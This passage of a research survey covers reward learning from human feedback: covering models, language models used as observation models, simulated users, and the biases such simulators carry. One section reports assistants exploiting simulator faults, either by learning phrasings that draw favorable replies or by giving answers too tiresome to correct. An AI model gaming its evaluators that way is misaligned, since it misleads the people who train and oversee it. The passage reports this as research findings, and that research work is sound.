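Stories 2 and 4 contain only non-linear storytelling and moral lessons, so we can use their ratings to work out the weights of those two features, which are 2 and −1. The other two ratings then give weights of −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. These four ratings are enough to predict what Alice would think of any story, if these four features are all she cares about.

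Feedback doesn't always determine the weights. In another example, a reviewer rates blocks of computer code and misses the security flaw in the only block that has one. The weight on security flaws then has no effect on any rating, so the learner could conclude that the reviewer likes security flaws. Lang and Forré call what the feedback leaves undetermined the ambiguity, and they prove that it consists of exactly the changes to the weights that would alter the true value of some behavior without altering any of the feedback.

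The ambiguity disappears if the reviewer also sees a block in which they do notice the flaw. Suppose they rate valid code 1 when it seems safe and −4 when they notice the flaw. The weight on the flaw must then be −5. If the learner can identify a block rated 1 in which the reviewer missed the flaw, it can correct that block's value to −4. People therefore don't have to catch every problem, but they have to catch each kind sometimes, and the learner has to be able to identify the ones they missed.

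Prior knowledge of people's preferences can also remove ambiguity. If children who like scary stories always dislike moral lessons to the same degree, the learner doesn't need Alice's rating of story 3.

Nobody knows exactly what features a person has in mind, so Lang and Forré introduce a covering model, which can represent every combination of true values and feedback that the person's real belief model allows. They prove that if a covering model has no ambiguity of its own, any weights that fit the feedback will give the right values, even if the model's features differ from the person's.

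These two requirements are in tension, because a model that allows more possibilities tends to leave more of them undecided. In one example, a robot hand has to press a button on a small grid, and the evaluator sees only part of each position. A model that treats mirror-image positions as equally good identifies the correct reward. A more permissive model that lets them differ also covers the evaluator's beliefs but can't determine the reward.

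Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from a large model such as a language model. The model's internal representations, which are lists of numbers it produces as it reads, would replace the hand-written features. One version of the model would read the full record of what the AI system did. A second version would read only what the evaluator saw, and would ideally understand it as the evaluator did. Researchers would train a simple scoring rule on the second version's representations to predict the evaluator's feedback, then apply the same rule to the first version's representations.

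The hardest part is giving the evaluator's version the same blind spots as a person. If the evaluator can't see some of what happened, hiding the same information from the model may be enough. If the evaluator lacks skill or knowledge, Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, training it to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version.

They call this the most speculative part of their proposal. A model can write like someone who missed the flaw while its internal representations still encode the flaw, and researchers have sometimes detected from those representations that a model's output is false. Centaur's representations help to predict brain activity in people doing the same task, which is some evidence in the other direction. But the simulated people who knew the melting point of aluminum suggest that a model's knowledge is hard to hide even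 in its writing.

Lang and Forré prove their results about ambiguity and covering models, but they did not test their proposed construction from large models. The proofs assume that people give exact numerical scores and that value is a simple weighted sum. Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, and the guarantee no longer holds for comparisons when a large model's representations are used. The theory deals only with false beliefs, so it would not help with the hurried user, who understood both answers. Lang and Forré leave it to future work to combine the theory with models of how people choose.

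### What existing systems ask a language model

CLIPS, a system built by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, uses a language model to predict what a person would say. For each possible goal, a planner works out what the person and the assistant would do together. The person is assumed to mention some of the planned actions, and the language model gives the probability of their exact words. For example, if someone puts out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", the assistant can infer from the plates how many to bring.

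In a puzzle game and a simulated household, CLIPS inferred goals more accurately and gave more useful help than GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It also beat a system that followed instructions literally, and its inferences closely matched those of human raters. But the language model handles only the wording, while the Boltzmann model predicts the person's actions, so CLIPS doesn't test whether a language model can predict human mistakes. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, described earlier, uses a language model to judge how likely an action is under each candidate.

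In other systems, the language model infers the preference directly. MAPLE uses a language model to turn the user's description into weights and a Boltzmann model to interpret the user's choices between routes, so a hurried choice would still mislead it. After five comparisons, MAPLE predicted preferences between new routes with 85–88% accuracy, depending on the language model, while a method that used only the comparisons reached 79%. The gap narrowed with more comparisons.

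Using a language model can also make plans worse. In a household robot task, MAPLE with GPT-4o-mini produced much worse plans than the method without a language model, because GPT-4o-mini inferred badly wrong weights from some instructions. Mahmud and colleagues tested only simulated users and leave studies with real users to future work.

People often give writing assistants feedback without meaning to, by editing a draft before they use it. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues developed a way to learn from these edits in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024). For example, a user might turn a paragraph about the history of farming into bullet points. The language model describes the preference behind the user's edits and uses that description when it writes the next draft. The aim is to reduce the total amount of editing.

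The method beat the alternatives on two writing tasks, but GPT-4 simulated the user, so the tests showed only that one language model could learn from another's edits. Real users may leave a bad paragraph alone because they are tired or think it is good enough. A system without an observation model has no principled way to distinguish these cases from approval.

Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, also ask the language model for the preference directly. Suppose someone shows a robot how to throw away a can, and moves the robot's arm differently when there is a laptop on the table. The instruction doesn't explain the change, so the system gives GPT-4 both scenes and asks what hidden preferences could explain it and how likely each one is. GPT-4 might suggest that the person wants to keep the can away from electronics. If no explanation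 stands out, the robot asks the person.

Peng and colleagues report that this worked in simulations, in a study with users and on a real robot. However, GPT-4's prompt includes only the fact that the behavior changed, not how it changed. The prompt would have been the same if the person had moved the can toward the laptop, so the answer depends heavily on what people usually want.

Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to infer rewards directly from examples of behavior, without a language model or a model of the person's response. They prove that with unlimited data and a suitable network, this method does as well on average as the behavior allows if new users behave like those in the training data.

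In one test, a simulated robot arm had to move an object, but the demonstrations only pointed toward the destination and never picked anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. The network had learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations with known rewards. Nobody has data like this about what people want from a chatbot, which is the main reason to consider a language model instead.

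### Interpreting people or replacing them

Developers already use language models in place of human feedback. In AI feedback, a model judges answers by written principles, which Lang and Forré describe as "omitting humans from the evaluation process". AlpacaFarm, a 2023 research toolkit, had language models imitate paid annotators by choosing the better of two answers, so that researchers could test training methods more cheaply.

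An observation model may use the same language model as a simulated annotator, and even a similar prompt, but it needs a real person's response to interpret. The difference matters most when that response is unexpected, because an unexpected choice can change the learner's beliefs more than any other, while a user who would have disagreed with the simulated annotators has no influence on the result.

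Even perfectly accurate simulated annotators would not solve the problem of the hurried user. Suppose all users are in a hurry, and half value brevity while half value thoroughness. The annotators would correctly pick the shorter answer 75% of the time, and an assistant trained on their choices would learn to be brief with everyone. An observation model with the same probabilities could infer from ten real choices by the user in the example, with 96% confidence, that this person wants thorough answers.

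## Would the preferences inferred this way be right?

The 96% confidence about the hurried user is justified only if the simulator's probabilities are correct. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of whether a language model's assumptions about people are accurate enough to infer preferences this way. It examines how models predict people's choices and what models infer about a person's preferences from a choice.

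### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

The first task used gambles, such as a choice between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so both options here have an expected value of $5. Liu and colleagues took 9,831 such choices, each answered by at least 15 people, from a large collection. They asked five models what a participant would choose, then compared the predictions with people's real choices and with always taking the option with the higher expected value. The table gives the correlations when the models reasoned step by step.

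| | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the expected-value rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | | 0.48 |

People followed the rule only loosely, but the two GPT-4 models predicted they would follow it almost perfectly. The results were similar when the team asked what share of people would take each gamble, or told the models to choose as if they were participants. When the team asked GPT-4o what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to people's actual choices.

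Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier and followed neither people nor the rule closely. Reasoning raised GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with people's choices from 0.60 to 0.64, but it also raised the mean squared error from 0.137 to 0.160, probably because the predicted probabilities moved close to 0 or 1. Reward learning needs probabilities, so the version with reasoning could be the worse observation model despite its higher correlation.

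The second task came from a 2017 psychology experiment. Participants ranked 47 choices between groups of candies by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy. Taking that candy instead of two others, for example, is stronger evidence than taking it instead of one. Another version used electric shocks. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97 for candies and 0.87 for shocks. People's candy rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a formula that assumes the chooser is almost perfectly rational.

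The best models interpreted choices much as people do, and both assumed people are more rational than they are. This is reassuring if the aim is an assistant that understands its user about as well as a stranger would. But this similarity doesn't show that the inferences were right, because the experiment had no true preferences to compare them with.

All five models are now old, and the newer evidence is mostly about what models choose for themselves. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same gambles. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason before they answer, correlated with the expected-value rule at 0.86 to 1. The correlation for people was 0.14, probably because the team had picked gambles on which people tend to break the rule. No leading model's choices correlated with people's above 0.42. In *The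 psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 accepted 99% of the gambles worth more than the sure alternative and 3% of those worth less. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 84% and 11%. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that models were consistently more rational when they reasoned first.

A model that itself maximizes expected value could still predict that people won't. But *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) found it hard to get GPT-5 to judge games as a novice would. In the same study, reasoning models generally came closer to people's judgments than other models did, so better reasoning doesn't always make a worse simulator. People's choices between gambles aren't especially hard to predict. Liu and colleagues note that simple machine learning models had already captured the choices in their collection after training on them, so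 designers could correct this particular error wherever they have similar data.

### How errors in the simulator change the inferred preference

Earlier sections described three errors that researchers have measured in simulated people. The illustrative figures below show how each error could change an inferred preference.

The first error is exaggerating an effect. Suppose a person values A at 0.3 more than B, and A comes first, which adds 1 to its appeal, as in the earlier example. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the log-odds of choosing A (the natural logarithm of the odds) are 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, so the person picks A 79% of the time. The learner should subtract 1 to recover the 0.3. Ashokkumar's team found simulated effects about twice as large as the real ones. If a simulator doubled the order effect in this example, the learner would subtract 2 and infer a preference for B, at −0.7.

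| True preference for A | How often the person picks A when it comes first | Inferred if the learner ignores the order | Inferred if the simulator doubles the order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 79% | +1.3 | −0.7 |
| −0.3 | 67% | +0.7 | −1.3 |

Both people seem to prefer A if the learner ignores the order, and B if it uses the simulator. For the person who does prefer A, the inferred preference has the wrong sign if the simulator exaggerates the order effect by more than 30%. Swapping the order would reveal this error, because the log-odds would change by 2 when the simulator predicts a change of 4.

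A simulator can also exaggerate the differences between types of people, as Pew's digital twins did with demographic groups. Suppose people who value privacy refuse an app's request for their data 70% of the time, and other people refuse 50% of the time. If the two types are equally common, someone who refuses five times has an 84% chance of valuing privacy, because each refusal multiplies the odds by 1.4. If a simulator puts the refusal rates at 90% and 30%, each refusal triples the odds, and the learner's estimate rises to 99.6%. About one in six users who refuse five times don't particularly value privacy, but the learner's estimate implies only one in 244.

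This kind of overconfidence also makes the assistant stop asking questions too soon. If it asks until it is 95% sure, it will stop after three refusals, when it should be only 73% sure. With the correct probabilities, it would need nine refusals.

Designers can make the learner more cautious by raising each ratio of probabilities to a power below 1. In this example, a power of 0.3 brings the 99.6% back to 84%. They would need human data to choose the power. Making the learner more cautious also can't correct a preference with the wrong sign. A learner that doubles the order effect would still become certain of the wrong answer, but more slowly.

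The third error is poor prediction of individuals. In Peng's mega-study, the digital twins' answers to a typical question had a correlation of only about 0.20 with those of the people they represented. A simulator like this may base its predictions on the user's group and barely change them when the candidate preference changes.

Suppose 80% of a group wants brief answers, but one user in it wants thorough ones. People who want brevity pick the shorter answer 90% of the time, and people who want thoroughness pick it 30% of the time. The simulator predicts 75% and 70%, respectively. After the user has picked three short answers and seven long ones, a learner with the correct probabilities would be almost certain that the user wants thoroughness. A learner using the simulator would still lean toward the group's typical preference, putting the probability that the user wants brevity at 58%.

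A more sophisticated model of the user isn't necessarily safer. People who know that a machine is learning from them may try to teach it by choosing whatever makes their preferences clearest. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) proved that when a robot doesn't know whether a person is teaching, taking behavior literally is more robust to a wrong assumption than reading it as teaching. Their experiments with human data supported this. A designer who tells a simulator that users are trying to teach the assistant would therefore make the riskier assumption.

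### What can human data check?

As with the 60/40 split described earlier, human data can confirm a simulator's predictions without showing how much of a choice comes from preference and how much from error. Suppose 70% of people take $50 for certain over a 50% chance of $120, which is worth $60 on average. They may want safety, or they may want the most money on average but misjudge the odds. An assistant that manages savings should choose safe investments in the first case and explain the odds in the second.

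*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a version of this problem arises for someone who learns from experience. Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between slot machines that pay out 80% and 40% of the time, but overlooks a quarter of the wins. To this person, the machines seem to pay out 60% and 30% of the time. Someone who notices every win, playing machines that really pay out 60% and 30% of the time, would behave the same way. An observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which person is playing, but an assistant that can also see the payouts would be in a better position.

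Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect some biases by intervening. A person with confirmation bias discounts results that contradict what they expect, and may stay with the worse machine forever. If the observer makes that machine lose many times in a row, an unbiased player will leave and a biased one will probably stay. This test doesn't detect a player who overlooks wins, because a run of losses looks the same to that player as to an unbiased one. Few users would welcome an assistant that makes things go wrong to see how they react, so this method may have little practical use.

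Better experiments can at least check more than the final choice. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. Some prompts described a setting that encourages people to focus on quality, such as a page of staff picks, and others described one that encourages a focus on price, such as a page sorted by price. Every model chose the premium product more often in the quality-focused settings, as people do.

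The team then made small changes to price and quality to measure how much weight each had, which was possible for ten of the models. According to the theory the team was testing, people in the first kind of setting care more about quality and less about price. Both weights moved in the expected direction in only 26% of the combinations of model and setting. In 62%, only one did. A reward learner tries to infer these weights, so a simulator could get the choices right and still lead the learner to the wrong preferences. Sun and colleagues took the human pattern from theory and earlier studies, and their models were choosing for themselves.

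People's regrets and considered judgments are also evidence of their preferences. In the example with the $50, the assistant could explain the odds and offer the choice again. Suppose 90% of people who want safety would keep the $50, and 40% of people who had misjudged the odds would still keep it out of habit. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, a user who switches has a 14% chance of wanting safety, and one who keeps the $50 has a 69% chance.

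This evidence is useful, but it is also feedback and needs its own observation model. People regret good decisions that happened to turn out badly, and they may agree with an explanation just to end the conversation. Lang and Forré also note that people may not have full access to what they value. The method therefore assumes that a choice made after an explanation is a better guide to what someone wants than a choice made before it. This is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner can't do without assumptions of that kind. Most people would probably accept this one, and designers can state it openly, which is harder to do with the assumptions inside a language model.

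*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a language model in this role. The study used questions that tempt people into known errors, each with a correct answer and a typical biased one. Simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model then estimated the probability that bias explained each preference, and the learner lowered β when bias seemed likely, so that the preference counted for less.

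On the larger of two datasets, a model trained in this way answered correctly 67.6% of the time. It had scored 42.4% before the training, and it scored about 1.7% when trained with a fixed β. The gain depended on how well the language model could recognize each bias. Accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β for the 21 biases it recognized more than 85% of the time, but at most one point higher for the four it recognized less than 55% of the time.

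The team could choose its settings using examples with known answers, which most preferences don't have. When someone picks the gentler of two drafts, for example, a judge can't look up whether the choice was a mistake. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model to overrule what people say risks paternalism, but they reply that they discount feedback only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. That limit is reasonable, but it excludes much of what would be useful for an assistant to learn about its user.

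### Whose values does the simulator assume?

Developers train their models to behave in certain ways, and a simulator may attribute that behavior to the user. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer indirect evidence in *Inside you are many wolves*. They asked models what a speaker would say about another person's poem, cake or presentation, given the speaker's real opinion of it. They then used a model from cognitive science to estimate how much the answers reflected the goals of conveying the truth and sparing the other person's feelings.

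Models that reasoned before answering gave more weight to honesty. If a simulator gives the typical person that same weighting, a learner will infer from a user's ordinary tact that the user cares unusually little about honesty. The digital twins in Peng's mega-study had a similar fault, since they expressed less concern about targeted advertising than the people they represented.

One possible remedy is to combine simulators from several developers. A mixture of ten models did better than most of its members in HumanStudy-Bench, and the learner could be more cautious where the simulators disagree. But models from different companies can make the same mistakes. In the gambling study by Ge and colleagues, choices had correlations above 0.8 among the leading reasoning models and among the leading conversational models. If the errors of ten simulators had a pairwise correlation of 0.9, averaging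 their predictions would reduce the typical error by only about 5%, compared with 68% if the errors were uncorrelated.

In the models that Murthy and colleagues trained themselves, the choice of base model and its original training data had a more lasting effect on the balance between truth and feelings than the feedback data or the training method. This suggests that a mixture of different base models would be more useful than several post-trained versions of the same one.

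### Can an assistant exploit the simulator's faults?

An assistant trained to score highly with a simulated user may learn whatever the simulator responds to, including its faults. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small assistant in conversation with different simulated users, while other language models scored the conversations. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages to chatbots. In the final test, 283 people compared the assistants.

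The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator earned higher scores in training, but people preferred it to the original assistant only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58% of its comparisons with the original. In an automated test on real requests, personas made the role-playing simulator more useful, but it still did worse than the fine-tuned one. A larger model improved results only for the fine-tuned simulator.

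Role-playing simulators are easier to deal with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that 49% of GPT-4o's messages as a simulated customer were polite, compared with 15% of real customers' messages. A learner that assumed satisfied users were that polite would misclassify ordinary bluntness as displeasure. Fine-tuning on human text doesn't remove every difference. UserLM-8b, a simulator built much like Suh's fine-tuned one, gave nearly twice as many details, such as names and order numbers, per message as real customers did.

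*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes how this exploitation develops during training. In one experiment, an assistant trained with a simulated user whose replies hardly varied because its temperature was 0.1. The assistant scored well with that simulator, but its performance with a different simulated user rose and then fell as training continued. The researchers attribute this to the assistant learning phrasings that reliably drew favorable replies from the first simulator. The performance of an assistant trained with a more varied simulator, at a temperature of 1, did not show this decline.

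With an observation model, a real user can still object, which gives some protection. But the assistant would still be optimizing for preferences that the learner inferred using the simulator. If the simulator treats silence as approval, for example, an assistant could score well by giving answers that users find too tiresome to correct. Developers can expose some of these problems by using varied simulators and by testing the assistant with simulators it wasn't trained on. Suh and colleagues found that such tests gave a fair indication of how an assistant would do with people. But they can't expose a fault that all the simulators share, so developers would have to keep testing the assistant with people.

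### What if there is no settled preference to find?

All of these methods assume that the user already has a preference for the learner to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is often false, because people construct preferences from their reasons and values when they need to make a choice. These preferences can depend on the context and change over time, and people may have no fixed rate at which they would trade one value for another.

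Suppose someone choosing between a well-paid job abroad and a job near their aging parents leans one way on Monday and the other on Friday. A Boltzmann learner would conclude that they value the two jobs about equally. If they did, a slightly higher salary for the job abroad should settle the matter. For many people it wouldn't, because they haven't decided how to weigh money against family. A learner could test for this by slightly improving one option and seeing whether the person's choices shift. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing such preferences with a range of values or several scores instead of a single number.

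A simulator may correctly predict that people choose differently in different settings, but it can't show which choice reflects what the person really wants. Someone who buys expensive jam as a treat and cheap jam for the week may not be biased on either occasion. Kirk's talk *Putting the H Back in RLHF* describes research in which people's behavior toward AI systems often conflicted with what they said they wanted from those systems, especially over longer periods. A learner that had to explain both the behavior and the stated wants with one preference would have to treat one of them as an error.

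Asking the person what they prefer often works. A user usually knows, for example, whether they want a short summary or the full report. But someone who hasn't decided may form a preference in response to the question, and its wording can influence which one. In that case, an assistant could describe the considerations on each side and leave the decision open. To do this, it would have to detect that the person is undecided, and a learner that wrongly assigns 99.6% probability to one preference will not.

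Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that reward learning is suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. For a general assistant, they propose standards that fit its role, much as people expect certain conduct from a good doctor whatever a patient prefers that day. An assistant held to such standards would still have to infer some preferences, such as whether a user wants a short answer. The objection is therefore much stronger against a system that plans someone's life around inferred preferences than against one that learns how they like their emails written.

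### Testing with known goals

The most informative experiment would give people known goals and test whether a learner could infer those goals from their choices. Researchers could randomly assign each participant one of several goals, such as saving time or avoiding risk in a delivery game, and pay them according to how well they met it. They would collect choices under conditions that cause mistakes, such as time pressure or a misleading order of options. Three learners would get the same choices and the same list of possible goals. One would use a language model as its observation model, one a Boltzmann model, and one a cognitive model with specific biases, such as weighing losses more heavily than equal gains.

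Each learner would need the same access to human data, because the Boltzmann model's β and the cognitive model's biases have to be estimated from it. The researchers should count how often each learner finds the right goal and check whether the goals it gives a 90% probability are right 90% of the time. They should then calculate how much participants would earn if an assistant acted on the inferred goals, since some mistakes would reduce earnings far more than others. The game should be new, so that no description of it appears in the language model's training data.

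In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran much of this experiment without a language model. They taught people the scores in the delivery game described earlier, then asked them to compare pairs of short paths. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They then inferred the scores using both the standard model (people prefer the higher total) and the regret model (people prefer the better decisions).

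Neither model predicted individual answers well. The standard model typically gave a person's answer a probability of 54%, and the regret model 57%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even so, with about 180 comparisons or more, both recovered scores that led to nearly perfect deliveries. With about 90 or fewer, the regret model did so more often. An observation model can therefore predict single choices poorly and still be useful, as long as its errors don't all bias the inference in the same direction. The choice between models matters most when data are scarce, as they are for an assistant with a new user.

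Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the standard model, and without them it led to worse deliveries than random driving. They also proved that it can miss the goal entirely in some tasks. For example, if each move loses a point, the best plan is to reach the destination quickly, but if each move earns a point, the best plan is to keep driving forever. Under the standard model, comparisons between paths of equal length can't distinguish these two cases, because the points for each move cancel out.

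In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), 110 people each made 100 choices, knowing that more points meant a better chance of a bonus. Language models given the same tasks showed similar biases but learned differently from experience. The researchers did not try to infer anyone's goal.

| Study | Real people's choices? | Right answer known? | Uses a language model? | Tries to recover the goal? |
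|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues (Lunar Lander) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* | No, simulated | Yes, by calculation | Yes | Yes |
| Horter and colleagues | No, simulated | Yes | Yes | Yes |

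None of these studies compares all three kinds of learner on real people's choices. Such an experiment would not be expensive, since Knox's team needed only 50 usable participants. If a simulator recovered goals less often than a Boltzmann model even in a simple game, there would be little reason to trust it with harder cases. If it did better, researchers would still have to find out whether people make the same mistakes when they pursue their own goals. They could start by having participants choose their own goals and write them down, hidden from the learner, before they play.
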